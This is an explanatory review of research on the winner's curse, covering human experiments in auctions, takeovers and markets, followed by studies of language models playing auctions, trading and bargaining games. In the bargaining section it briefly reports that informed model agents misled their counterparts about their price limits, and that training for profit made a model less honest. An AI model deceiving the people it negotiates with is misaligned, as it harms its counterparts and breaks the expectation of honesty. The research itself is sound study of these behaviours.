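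The 30 people who improved might have connected the computer's choice with its apple only when they saw the choice. Eyster and Rabin had suggested that seeing an action might make people less cursed. Or the 30 might have understood the connection all along but failed to notice that their own decision counts only if the computer rejects.

To find out which, Louis sometimes offered participants the chance to pay 10 points to see the computer's choice before they drew their own apple. The information is worthless to someone who always rejects. It also seems worthless to someone who doesn't connect the computer's choice with its apple. But someone who sees the connection and overlooks when her decision counts will treat the computer's choice as a second apple from the barrel. If a fraction q of the apples in a bad barrel are bad, she will value the information at

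50 × q × (1 − q) points.

A second apple is worth 12.5 points when half the apples are bad, and it is worth more than its price of 10 only when between three and seven are bad. With fewer bad apples, the second one is unlikely to reveal a bad barrel, and with more, her own apple will probably reveal it anyway.

The people who improved paid 48% of the time, compared with about a third in the other two main groups. They also paid most often when about half the apples were bad, a pattern the other groups didn't show. This suggests that the people who improved understood what the computer's choice would reveal even before they saw it.

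The evidence has some weaknesses. Louis had not predicted the peak, and worked out the formula only after seeing the results. The sorting is rough because participants made, on average, only about two choices after drawing a good apple and seeing the computer reject. People who had no reason to pay did so a third of the time, perhaps out of curiosity or confusion. Louis also fitted a model to all the choices without sorting people first. It classed 51% of participants as cursed, 28% as failing only at contingent thinking and 21% as making neither mistake. When Louis added a type who stops being cursed on seeing the computer's choice, that type accounted for only 5% of people and barely improved the fit.

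Probability skills matter as well. Before the auctions with falling prices, Levin and colleagues gave participants puzzles about colored cards. In one, a deck has two cards, one black on both sides and one black on one side and white on the other. If a randomly drawn card shows black, the chance that its hidden side is also black is two thirds, but about 60% of participants said one half.

In another puzzle, people had to say how much an expert who wins 60 euros for guessing the color of the hidden side should pay to look at the visible side first. The answer is nothing, because black is the best guess whichever color is showing. People who did better on either kind of puzzle allowed more for the winner's curse in the auctions, even after the researchers controlled for their college admission test scores. The link with the second puzzle is harder to interpret, since most people's answers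 were so far off that they may have misunderstood the question.

### When people do respond

Ali, Mihm and colleagues (2021), in *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory*, found that many people treat an informed partner differently from an uninformed one, which suggests that they do connect agreement with information. In their game, two players vote for a safe option or a risky one. The safe option pays each of them $12 in some rounds and $16 in others. The risky option goes ahead only if both vote for it, and a coin flip decides whether each player gets $10 or $20. In some rounds the players' interests are opposed, so one gets $10 and the other $20, while in others their interests are shared, so both get the same amount.

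Suppose Ben knows how the coin landed and Ann does not. If their interests are opposed, he will vote for the risky option only when it is bad for her, so she should choose the safe one. If their interests are shared, he will vote for the risky option only when it is good for both, so she should vote for it too. The table shows how often people in Ann's position chose the risky option in the two situations where ignoring Ben's information tends to lead to the wrong choice.

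| Situation | Right choice when Ben is informed | Ben uninformed | Ben informed | A computer in Ben's place, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed interests, safe option pays $12 | Safe | 78% | 48% | 23% |
| Shared interests, safe option pays $16 | Risky | 8% | 33% | 46% |

People clearly reacted to Ben being informed. A dislike of unequal payoffs cannot explain this, because the possible payoffs were the same when neither player was informed. Even so, about half made the mistake when interests were opposed and the partner was human.

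Some of those mistakes may have come from players' doubts about how their partners would vote. Informed players sometimes voted against their own interests, so choosing the risky option cost someone in Ann's position only about 40 cents on average. When a computer that followed a known rule replaced the partner, the error rate fell by half. Ali and colleagues estimate that uncertainty about the partner accounts for about a quarter of all departures from theory.

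Several features of the design may have made the inference easier than in other experiments. Ben knows the outcome for certain and Ann has no information of her own, whereas in the swap game she has to weigh two unreliable signals. The conclusion in Ali and colleagues' game is also a yes or no, while a bidder has to work out how much to lower a bid. When interests are opposed, the payoffs also make it obvious that one player's gain is the other's loss.

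The procedure may also have helped. Participants first practised the voting rule and then played the version where neither player was informed, which would have made it easier to notice the change when one player was informed. They also answered 15 questions about the rules and could earn $10 for getting a set of them right. The instructions contained no hint about what a partner's vote meant, but people who know that the risky option needs two votes already have part of what they need to work out the answer. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so we don't know which matters most.

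Participants were better at suspecting an opponent than at trusting an ally. When they played with the computer, 74% chose correctly in both rounds with opposed interests, but only 43% did in both rounds with shared interests. Cursed equilibrium and level-k can explain this gap only if people dislike risk much more than these participants did. When Ali and colleagues tested this, only about 2% preferred a certain $12 to an even chance of $10 or $20.

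After these rounds, the participants answered questions about what the computer's vote revealed, and 89% got them all right. When they played again, the share who chose correctly in every situation rose from 40% to 57%. Of those who still made mistakes, 77% had answered all the questions correctly. These participants knew what the computer's vote would mean but did not use that knowledge when choosing their own vote.

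### Cursed players who may be wrong about each other

Cursed equilibrium assumes that players know how often others take each action. That is most plausible for people with much experience, but experience tends to weaken the mistake. Many deals that economists want to explain also happen only once. Cohen and Li therefore keep the missed inference and drop the assumption that beliefs about play are correct. In their theory, players can expect others to do anything that would make sense to a cursed player who reasons the same way. To find the actions the theory allows, one starts with every action and repeatedly deletes those that are not a cursed player's best reply to any remaining belief.

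One of their examples shows where the missed inference matters. Conditions are good with probability 75% and bad otherwise. Ben knows which, and joins a project only if they are good. Ann does not know, and must decide whether to enter. Staying out pays her nothing, and entering pays the following.

| | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ben joins | 1 | 1 |
| Ben stays out | −1 | −5 |

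A rational Ann realizes that Ben will be absent only when conditions are bad, so entering is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5, and she stays out. A cursed Ann also expects Ben to be absent a quarter of the time, but she thinks conditions are just as likely to be good when he is absent as when he is present. She therefore values entering without him at 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (−5) = −2 and entering overall at 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25, so she enters.

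The theory gives a way to distinguish cursedness from too few steps of reasoning. A level-1 Ann who thinks Ben is flipping a coin stays out, because she expects to lose 0.5. She would enter only if she thought the chance of his joining was at least two thirds. Players at level 2 and above realise what his absence means and stay out. A cursed Ann enters however many steps ahead she thinks, because she makes the same mistake at each step.

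The theory drops the assumption of correct beliefs, so it can explain mistakes by people who are new to a game. Cohen and Li show that a version of it predicts the direction of the errors in Holt and Sherman's takeover experiment, where buyers bid too high in one range and too low in another. It also allows some bets that cursed equilibrium rules out, because the beliefs that lead to those bets make sense individually but cannot all be true at once. However, the theory is harder to prove wrong because it rules out less behavior in some games. It also doesn't help explain behavior with Charness and Levin's cards. The cards follow a known rule, so there are no beliefs about play to relax, and a cursed bidder should still bid zero when the cards are worth 0 or 99.

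### What the tests rule out

Wrong beliefs about other people cannot be the whole cause, because people also overbid for cards and voted wrongly alongside computers whose rules they knew. Trouble imagining events cannot be the whole cause either, because people made mistakes even after seeing the events happen. After drawing a good apple and seeing the computer reject the barrel, they still accepted the barrel 40% of the time. Second movers in the compromise game also set their cutpoints too high after seeing the other player compromise.

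The experiments also count against simpler explanations. A taste for gambling does not fit the lottery results, or the voting problem, where the mistake turns a certain prize into a 70% chance of one. Poor arithmetic makes things worse in auctions, but most people also get the voting problem wrong, and it needs almost no arithmetic. People do not simply ignore what others know either, since many of Ali and colleagues' participants changed their choices when their partner had information.

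It is less clear whether people cannot imagine being in a situation that has not happened or don't make the effort. Esponda and Vespa think inability is more likely but consider the question open. The people who answered every question about the computer's vote and then ignored it were evidently able to take each step, which fits Magnani and Oprea's suspicion that people are saving effort.

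## What practice, feedback and expertise change

Many people in Ali and colleagues' experiment knew what a partner's vote would reveal but did not use that knowledge. If such people are saving effort, losing money should persuade them to make the inference. But practice did not remove the error in the compromise game, and it has helped little more in the takeover game, although Thaler notes that economists often expect people to learn to avoid a trap after falling into it once or twice. Casari, Zhang and Jackson (2015) reviewed nine takeover experiments in *Same Process, Different Outcomes* and found none in which a reasonable amount of experience and feedback eliminated the winner's curse.

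### Twenty rounds of takeover bids

Ball and colleagues had 69 MBA students work through the takeover problem twenty times for money. After each bid, a computer showed them the company's value, whether the owner had accepted, and what they had gained or lost. Thaler reports that five of the 69 learned to bid a dollar or less, starting in the eighth round on average. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average bid drifted up over the last few rounds.

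The results of a $60 bid show why this feedback taught so little.

| Value of the shares to the owner | Share of rounds | Buyer's average result | What the buyer may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $60 (owner refuses) | 40% | 0 | A higher bid would have bought a good company |
| $40 to $60 | 20% | +$15 | The bid was good, though a lower one would have earned more |
| Below $40 | 40% | −$30 | The bid was too high |

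Any accepted bid up to $100, including $60, makes money one time in three, because the buyer gains whenever the shares are worth more than two thirds of her bid to the owner. Lowering her bid from $60 to $50 cuts her average loss per bid from $9 to $6.25 but doesn't make her purchases profitable more often. Single results typically vary by about $20 around their average, so she would need almost 400 rounds of each bid to see the difference reliably by trying both. If she used the revealed values to work out what each bid would have earned on the same companies, she would still need about 50 rounds.

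Someone who always bid $60 would lose about $180 a share on average over twenty rounds, with about a one in thirty chance of breaking even. Most of the students probably had enough evidence that they were losing, but they had much less evidence about what to do instead.

Reacting sensibly to each result can also lead to bad bids. Suppose a buyer raises her bid by a dollar after every refusal and lowers it by a dollar after every purchase. Her bids will settle around $50, where refusals and purchases are equally common, and she will keep losing money. The students' average bid after twenty rounds was $55, close to this level.

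Buyers have a clear but not strong tendency to raise their bids after a refusal and lower them after a purchase. Cosma and Panaccione (2026), in *The Archer in the Mist*, analysed the bids of the 188 buyers in Di Cagno and colleagues' 30-round experiment. After a refusal, buyers raised their next bid 50% of the time and lowered it 31% of the time. After a purchase, they lowered it 52% of the time and raised it 37% of the time. If unchanged bids count as consistent with this pattern, buyers followed it 66% of the time, compared with the 57% expected if their bids had been unrelated to the last result.

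In that experiment, the previous round's result was a poor guide to the next bid, because the owner's value as a fraction of the buyer's changed every round, and the best bid changed with it. The average bid rose steadily with the fraction, although the best bid drops to zero once the fraction passes one half. Buyers mostly bid too low when they should have bought and too high when they should have stayed out.

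### Markets where trade fell

People learned much more in the market that Angrisani and colleagues ran with little noise and no commission, where trade fell from 30% of pairs to 7%. After every round, participants saw the asset's true value, the prices set by all four people they could have traded with, the price of any trade and their own payoff. Over the session they saw the results of 120 possible trades, compared with 20 bids for a takeover buyer.

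The remedy was also simpler, because a participant could protect herself against any kind of loss by widening the gap between her buying and selling prices. The average gap grew from 24 pence to 39 pence. After losing money in a round, participants set a gap about 10 pence wider than after a round in which they had not traded. When each side received a commission for trading, this difference was only about 3 pence, and trade did not decline steadily.

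Trade fell much less in the noisier market, where the lesson was harder to learn. Participants could more easily blame a loss on bad luck, and their losses were less closely tied to what the other side knew, because private clues made up less of the value.

The decline in trade does not prove that participants had learned to ask why someone was willing to trade with them, because a person who becomes more cautious after losing money will trade less whether or not she understands the reason for the loss. Angrisani and colleagues calculated that, in the market with little noise, a perfectly rational trader could have earned 1.7 pence per possible trade against their participants in the early rounds but only 0.7 pence in the last ones. These potential earnings fell mainly because willing partners had become scarce. Trading prices reflected private information only slightly better than before.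 But the gap also widened by about 16 pence over the session for reasons that participants' own results did not explain, so some of them may have been working the problem out.

### Partners who get worse over time

In a market where the right answer is never to trade, players who are merely cautious behave the same way as players who understand the game. Araujo, Wang and Wilson, in *The Times They Are a-Changing*, designed a game in which the two groups behave differently. Four balls are each worth between 1 and 100 points, and about half of all balls are worth either 1 or 100. Three players hold one ball each, and the fourth is unclaimed. In each of the first two rounds, a player who does not yet know her ball's value has an even chance of learning it, and in the third round she learns it for certain. Once she knows, she either keeps the ball or swaps it for the unclaimed one. If she swaps,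 her old ball becomes the unclaimed one.

When the first player moves in round one, no one has touched the unclaimed ball. It is worth 50.5 on average, so she should keep any ball worth 51 or more. The next player has to allow for a one-in-four chance that the first has already swapped, since the first would have had to learn her ball's value and find it low. A ball that someone has given up is worth only about 13 on average, so the unclaimed ball is now worth about 41 on average. Its expected value keeps falling as more players get rid of bad balls.

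Players should therefore lower their cutpoint over time. In a control version with no other players, the unclaimed balls never get worse, so the cutpoint should stay at 51. The table shows the lowest value the first player should keep and what players chose after ten games of practice.

| Round in which she learns her ball's value | Best cutpoint | Average cutpoint, games 11–20 | Average cutpoint with no other players |
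|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 47 | 55 |
| 2 | 35 | 43 | 54 |
| 3 | 28 | 39 | 54 |

The averages combine two kinds of player. About a third lowered their cutpoints as a game went on. They already did so in the earliest games where the researchers could measure it, and some could explain the reason to others. The other two thirds did not lower their cutpoints within a game, even after twenty games. They did lower them from one game to the next, but they did this in round one too, where the first player has no reason to expect a bad ball. These players had learned that swapping tends to disappoint, but not in which rounds to expect it.

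More information hardly helped participants. Araujo and colleagues showed some groups everyone's choices after each game and let others watch the swaps as they happened. In another version, players discussed strategy before the last game with people who would share their earnings. Around a quarter of participants explained in the chat why the unclaimed ball gets worse, but average choices did not change significantly.

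### Experience that does not carry over

A similar pattern appears in auctions where each bidder receives an estimate of an item's common value. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) summarises early experiments in which newcomers lost an average of $2.57 per auction over the first nine, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90. Two fifths of the newcomers went bankrupt.

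People who had taken part in at least one earlier experiment did better in auctions with three or four bidders, earning $4.32 per auction when equilibrium bidding would have earned $7.48. But when the same people bid in groups of six or seven, they lost $0.54 per auction, while equilibrium bidding would have earned $4.82.

Participants in these experiments seem to have learned how much to take off their estimates, but not why. If estimates can be wrong by up to $12 either way, the bidder with the highest estimate should expect it to exceed the item's value by about $7 when there are four bidders and $9 when there are seven. She should bid below her estimate by that amount, plus a margin for profit. Thaler reports that participants instead bid more aggressively as the groups grew.

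Even the improvement in small groups may overstate what any one person learned. Casari, Ham and Kagel (2007) show in *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects* that bidders who went bankrupt or earned little were less likely to come back. Returning bidders therefore do better than newcomers partly because weaker bidders have dropped out. They also found that, among newcomers, economics and business students were much more likely than others to fall for the winner's curse.

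### Taking the other side

A buyer who has played the owner, refusing low prices for good companies and accepting them for bad ones, might find it easier to see what acceptance means. Tan designed an experiment on whether experience in different roles changes how cursed people are in a takeover game. Two other experiments suggest the effect may be limited. The people who overbid for Charness and Levin's cards already knew exactly which bids would win a card, so understanding better how owners decide would not have helped them. In Carrillo and Palfrey's trading experiment, students alternated between buying and selling but still set selling prices that lost money. That experiment had no comparison group who stayed in one role, so we can't tell whether alternating reduced the error.

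### Deciding in groups

If one member of a group works out the answer, she can explain it to the others. Casari, Zhang and Jackson tested this with a takeover game in which a computer played the owner. In the easy version, the company had five possible values and the best bid was 60. In the hard version, it had a hundred possible values, from 21 to 120, the best bid was 42, and any bid above 63 lost money on average. Everyone first bid alone for six rounds. In the next twenty, some continued alone while others joined groups of three, who proposed bids, chatted for up to two minutes and had to agree on a single bid.

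| | Best or nearly best bids, first six rounds | Best or nearly best bids, last eight rounds | Bids that lose on average, first six rounds | Bids that lose on average, last eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, individuals | 36% | 35% | 20% | 19% |
| Easy, groups | 31% | 52% | 18% | 11% |
| Hard, individuals | 16% | 23% | 70% | 68% |
| Hard, groups | 22% | 18% | 64% | 49% |

Groups improved in the easy version as soon as they began to decide together. In the hard version they got worse at first, and 75% of their bids in their first six rounds together lost money on average. They recovered later, but none of the changes from start to finish in the hard version was statistically significant, and there were only ten groups.

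When members disagreed, groups usually adopted the middle proposal rather than the best one. This explains why discussion helped in the easy version and hurt in the hard one. Suppose a group makes a losing bid whenever at least two of its three members propose one. If 18% of individual bids are losing bids, as in the easy version, about 9% of groups will make one. If 64% are, as in the hard version, about 71% of groups will. Both figures are close to the groups' actual rates, at least in the early rounds of the hard version.

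If one member who knew the best bid could always persuade the others, groups would have bid correctly about two thirds of the time in the easy version and about half the time in the hard one. Over the twenty rounds, they did so 51% and 13% of the time. Groups can therefore protect their members from unusual mistakes but may reinforce common ones.

### Professional bidders

Construction companies regularly bid for projects without knowing exactly what the work will cost. In *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989) invited executives with an average of over 20 years in the industry to bid to supply an item. Nobody knew what it would cost, but each bidder received an estimate. The lowest bid won, so the winner was often the person who had most underestimated the cost.

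With four bidders, the executives lost an average of $1.01 per auction, while equilibrium bidding would have earned them $5.42. Economics students lost $0.37, while equilibrium bidding would have earned them $5.02. The two groups did not differ significantly in average profit or in how often the winning bid was too low. The executives lost more when the number of bidders rose to seven. They raised their bids slightly, which was the right response, but not by enough.

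Only five executives took part. Their average loss was small enough to be due to chance, but their shortfall from $5.42 was not. Dyer and colleagues reject the idea that the executives were careless, because the executives asked relevant questions, responded to their estimates and could have earned almost $100 each in three hours.

People who made such mistakes at work would go out of business. One possible reason the executives do not is that real contracts offer protection, for example by allowing firms to renegotiate when a project changes. Another is that real bids depend partly on each firm's own costs, which reduces what a rival's higher bid reveals. After hearing the instructions, one executive asked what his overhead was. Dyer and colleagues think the main reason is that the executives had learned rules of thumb for particular kinds of project that did not help in the laboratory.

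In *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments* (Harrison and List, 2007), the bidders were dealers and other visitors at a sportscard show in Tucson. Dealers in familiar roles did not fall for the winner's curse, whether they bid for cards or for an abstract item in a laboratory auction. They could not return goods or renegotiate in these auctions, which suggests that those protections are not the only reason they normally avoid losses. Their rules of thumb worked for an unfamiliar item, while the executives' apparently did not. However, dealers usually know at least as much as the people they bid against, and they often fell for the curse when Harrison and List gave them less information than their rivals.

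Large stakes and long experience do not guarantee good bidding outside the laboratory either. Thaler describes a study by Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau of 18 firms and consortiums that bid for oil and gas leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Twelve would have earned more by cutting all their bids by the same percentage, and the median firm should have bid about a third less. Some may have overlooked what winning revealed, but Kagel and Levin point out that the losses on tracts with many bidders could also have occurred because firms allowed for the winner's curse but expected fewer rivals.

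### What helped and by how much

| Experience | Result |
|---|---|
| Twenty rounds of takeover bids | 5 of 69 people learned to bid $1 or less; the average bid fell from $57 to $55 |
| Thirty rounds of trading, little noise | Trade fell from 30% to 7% of pairs |
| Thirty rounds of trading, much noise | Trade fell from 28.5% to 19.6% of pairs |
| Twenty games with a worsening pool | About a third adjusted to time, mostly from early on; the rest did not |
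| Returning for another auction experiment | Profits reached 58% of equilibrium in small groups, but bidders lost money in larger ones |
| Groups of three, easy takeover game | Best bids rose from 31% to 52% |
| Groups of three, hard takeover game | Best bids went from 22% to 18%, which could be chance |
| Career in construction | Losses similar to those of students |
| Dealing in sportscards | No winner's curse in familiar roles, but often in the role of the less informed bidder |

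## Language models in auctions, bargains and markets

People who learn to avoid losses in one market often lose money in the next, because they have learned a rule without the reason for it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could have a similar problem. Their training text almost certainly includes explanations of the winner's curse, but they may not recognise it in an unfamiliar deal.

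No published experiment appears to have had models play the takeover, betting, swap or compromise games that people played, which would be the most direct test. The nearest evidence comes from auctions, bargaining and markets. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which compares earlier results for models and people, concludes that models are usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to theory than people in bargaining, cooperation and coordination games. But a player can do well in many such games without considering what a partner's agreement reveals.

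An experiment tests conditioning on acceptance only if the other side knows something that affects what the deal is worth to you, and acts on that knowledge. Common-value auctions meet this condition, but haggling over a bag of rice does not if you already know what the rice is worth to you, because the seller's private information can then change only the price you get.

### Common-value auctions

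Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024, results revised September 2026) ran auctions with five models in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. Copies of the same model bid against each other, with instructions to maximise expected profit. In the common-value auctions, a computer drew a prize's value from between $20 and $29, then gave each bidder an estimate that could be up to $20 too high or too low. The instructions stated both ranges.

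GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, produced these results as the number of bidders rose. The winner of a first-price auction pays her own bid, while the winner of a second-price auction pays the second-highest bid.

| Bidders | Winner's average profit, first-price | Winners who made money, first-price | Winner's average profit, second-price | Winners who made money, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
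| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

Shah and colleagues interpret the losses as the winner's curse, which fits the fact that losses grow with the number of bidders. But the ranges they give for their common-value auctions suggest that a simpler mistake caused most of the losses, which was bidding more than any prize could be worth. The average prize was worth $24.50 and the average loss was about $5.50, so the average winning bid was about $30, above the maximum prize value of $29.

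An estimate of $35 by itself implies that the prize is worth between $15 and $55. The bidder already knows that it is worth between $20 and $29, so the estimate adds no information. The same is true of all estimates from $9 to $40, which make up more than three quarters of those bidders received. With any of these estimates, she should start from $24.50 and then adjust for what she can infer from winning. If her rivals' bids rise with their estimates, winning with an estimate of $35 lowers the expected value by only about $0.65 with four bidders and $1.25 with seven.

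A fully cursed bidder would skip this last step but still start from $24.50. Even if she bid the full amount she thought the prize was worth, she would lose less than $1 on average with seven bidders. GPT-4o lost $5.55, so most of its losses came from putting too much weight on its own estimate, an error that comes before any reasoning about other bidders. Its losses would still grow with the number of bidders, because the highest estimate rises with that number and GPT-4o apparently bid more when its estimate was higher.

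### Perfect play with private values

The other models can be compared only on a score that measures the percentage by which bidders deviated from the theoretical benchmark, with zero meaning perfect play. Shah and colleagues based the score for common values on profits, so its size cannot be compared with the scores for private values.

| Model | Private values, first-price | Private values, second-price | Common value, first-price | Common value, second-price |
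|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 | 60.0 | 40.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 | 54.1 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 | 59.5 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 54.9 | 53.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | 30.2 | 14.8 |

GPT-5-mini is the only one of the five models that Shah and colleagues class as a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before answering. It played almost perfectly with private values but made substantial errors with a common value.

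The private-value auctions have well-known solutions. In a second-price auction, a bidder should bid what the prize is worth to her, whatever the others do. In a first-price auction with three bidders whose values are drawn uniformly from a range starting at zero, she should bid two thirds of her value. Neither solution requires her to revise her estimate of what the prize is worth.

With a common value, a bidder has to combine her estimate with the stated range and then work out what she could infer from winning. Recalling a formula may even do harm. The standard correction for three bidders with errors of up to $20 is to subtract $10 from the highest estimate. That works when the prize could be worth almost anything, but in these auctions it would turn an estimate of $25 into $15 and one of $40 into $30, both outside the possible range. Near-perfect scores with private values are therefore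 weak evidence that a model can handle a common value.

Like people, all five models scored higher in the first-price common-value auctions than in the second-price ones. This is weaker evidence of human-like reasoning than it seems, because a bidder who submitted the same bids in both formats would lose more in the first-price auctions, where the winner pays her own bid. The models also erred in ways that people do not. In second-price auctions with private values, people who miss the best bid usually bid too much, but when GPT-4o missed it, it bid too little 81% of the time.

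All five models date from 2024 or 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. GPT-5-mini's common-value errors were about half the size of GPT-4o's, so newer models may well do better, but we can't tell from these results whether they have closed the gap.

In *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* (2026), agents based on ChatGPT and DeepSeek bid in common-value auctions against programs standing in for human bidders. When their estimates were high, the agents lowered their bids somewhat but still bid too much and suffered the winner's curse. When their estimates were low, they made little allowance for the chance that these were underestimates. A bidder who neglected only what winning reveals would still expect a very low estimate to be too low, so these agents, like GPT-4o, seem to have trusted their own estimates too much. Showing them the results of past auctions reduced the winner's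 curse, whereas GPT-4o did not improve over fifteen rounds of Shah and colleagues' private-value auctions.

### Hypothetical reasoning about a clock

A live clock reduced people's losses in Levin and colleagues' auctions, and rewording a problem helped in Esponda and Vespa's experiments. Shah and colleagues found similar effects for some language models. In second-price auctions where each bidder knew her own value, GPT-4o's average error was 10.7% with sealed bids but 0.8% when the price rose on a clock and each bidder decided at every step whether to stay in.

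They then kept the sealed bids and changed only the description, asking bidders to think of a bid as the price at which they would drop out of a rising-price clock auction. GPT-4o's error fell from 11.8% to 6.2%, and the share of its bids within 2% of the right one rose from 28% to 45%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell slightly, from 8.1% to 7.1%, but fewer of its bids were almost exactly right. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which started with the smallest error, got worse.

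The new description gave bidders no new facts, so some of GPT-4o's trouble was working out a bid's consequences in situations that had not happened yet. The result suggests that some models share people's difficulty with contingent thinking. It is not evidence for or against cursedness, because no bidder in these auctions needed to learn about the prize from anyone else.

### Learning from other traders

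Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether models can work out what other traders know from their trades. Three agents traded a security that paid £1 if the answer to a question was yes and nothing otherwise. The answer depended on three facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and each agent knew only some of them. The agents took turns trading with an automatic market maker, a program that is always willing to buy or sell and adjusts its price with each trade. An agent that cares only about its current trade should trade until the price equals its own probability of a yes. Together the agents knew enough to answer the question, so in theory the final price should be right.

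| Version | What each agent knows | The security pays if | The facts | Median probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two facts are true | All true | Almost 1 |
| Medium | One fact | All three are true | Two true, one false | Almost 1 |
| Hard | One fact | All three are true | All true | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Two facts | Exactly two are true | All true | 0.5 |

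In the hard version, Ann trades first and knows that her fact is true. The other two are both true a quarter of the time, so she sets the price at 0.25. Ben can infer that Ann's fact is true, because she would otherwise have set the price at zero. His own fact is also true, so he raises the price to 0.5. Cara, who trades last, concludes that both of their facts are true and raises it to 1. If the price started at 0.5, Ann sold to bring it down to 0.25 even though her news was good, and a careless trader could take the sale for bad news.

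The very hard version requires a longer chain of reasoning. The facts are A, B and C. Ann knows whether B and C are true, Ben knows whether A and C are true, and Cara knows whether A and B are true. Ann sees that both of her facts are true, so the security pays only if A is false, and she sets the price at 0.5. Ben also sees two true facts and leaves the price unchanged. Cara sees two true facts as well and has to work out whether C is true.

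If C were false, Ben would have known it. He would also have known that B was true, because if both were false, Ann would have known the security was worthless and set the price at zero. Ben would then have known that exactly two facts were true and pushed the price to 1. He left it at 0.5, so C must be true, and Cara should push the price to zero.

An agent who ignored the other trades would put the probability at 0.25 in the hard version and 0.5 in the very hard one. The median in the hard version was 0.73, so models often learned from trades. The median in the very hard version was 0.5, the same as if they had learned nothing, although some agents may have followed part of the chain and then hedged.

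Galanis ran the main markets in January 2026 with eight models, most of them small or older, and repeated the test in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable available. The newer models got the price right more often in the three easier versions. In the hardest version, their prices were less often confidently wrong but settled near 0.5. Neither telling the earlier models which conditions had helped in previous markets nor letting them post public comments improved their prices.

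Most people manage about two steps of such reasoning, and Galanis sees a similar limit in the models. The very hard version resembles a well-known logic puzzle whose solution is almost certainly in the models' training text. Galanis suggests that models may not recognize a problem when it looks different from the version they have read.

These markets test one half of conditioning on acceptance, which is inferring private information from other people's choices. Those choices had already happened and were reflected in the price. The agents did not have to imagine a partner agreeing, because the market maker trades with anyone. A model could therefore do well in these markets and still make Ann's mistake in the swap game.

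### What a seller's prices reveal about the seller

A buyer can also make a mistake by overlooking what the seller stands to gain. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studied this with GPT-5.1 agents in markets for expert services, such as car repair, where the customer cannot tell which service she needs.

Each customer is equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and having it solved is worth 10 to her. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. Experts post a price for each treatment before diagnosing the customer. In one version of the market, the customer can check which treatment she received but not whether she needed it.

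Suppose one expert charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, and another charges 3 and 6. The customer does better with the first expert, even though the second's offer looks better. The first makes a profit of 1 on either treatment and has no reason to cheat, so the customer gets the right one and gains 5 on average. The second makes 1 on the cheap treatment and nothing on the expensive one, so he always sells the cheap one, which solves her problem only half the time, and she gains 2 on average.

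GPT-5.1 customers chose mainly by how low the prices were and did not consider what the margins implied, even though they answered all the questions about the rules correctly. When the same market ran for sixteen rounds, most customers learned to buy, but experts without instructions to care about others kept cheating, and customers did not push them towards honesty. In single-round markets, customers mostly stayed away unless the rules forced experts to solve the problem or the experts had instructions to maximise the total gains.

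These markets do not strictly test conditioning on acceptance, because experts set their prices before they have any private information. A customer can still infer from the prices what an expert will want to do once he has it. A takeover buyer should ask why the other side would want the deal, and a model that misses this inference has skipped a closely related question.

### Bargaining with private values

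In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer and a seller bargain over ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice. Each has a private limit, the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will accept. In every round, both name a price and send a message, and they trade at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. The buyer's limit is always above the seller's, so both can gain from a trade.

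When one side knows both limits and the other knows only the range of its opponent's limit, the better-informed side should in theory get more, but with all five models it got less.

| Model | Buyer's share when both know both limits | Buyer's share when only the seller knows both | Seller's share when only the buyer knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% |
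| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the opening offers. The uninformed side made ambitious demands, and the informed side made concessions towards them. Informed agents also tended to mislead the other side about their limits, as scored by another model, but gained nothing from it. Training a model to earn more from bargaining made it a tougher and less honest negotiator.

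The setting has no adverse selection, although it resembles the used-car problem. A buyer who would pay $2.50 for the rice gains 50 cents at a price of $2, whatever the seller's limit is. She may regret not getting a better price, but she cannot discover that the rice is bad. The results show that models handle an information advantage badly, but not whether they would notice a disadvantage that made the deal a loss.

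Some models accept losing deals even with private values. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) includes cases where no price could benefit both sides. GPT-4.1, playing the seller against OpenAI's reasoning model o3, agreed to a loss in 11.5% of these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. When o3 faced a copy of itself, it never agreed to a loss. Where both sides could gain, models lost money through their own error in fewer than 1% of deals. A seller needs to know only her own limit to see that a price is too low, so the losses more likely come from giving in to a persistent buyer than from missing an inference.

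### Markets where models trade too little

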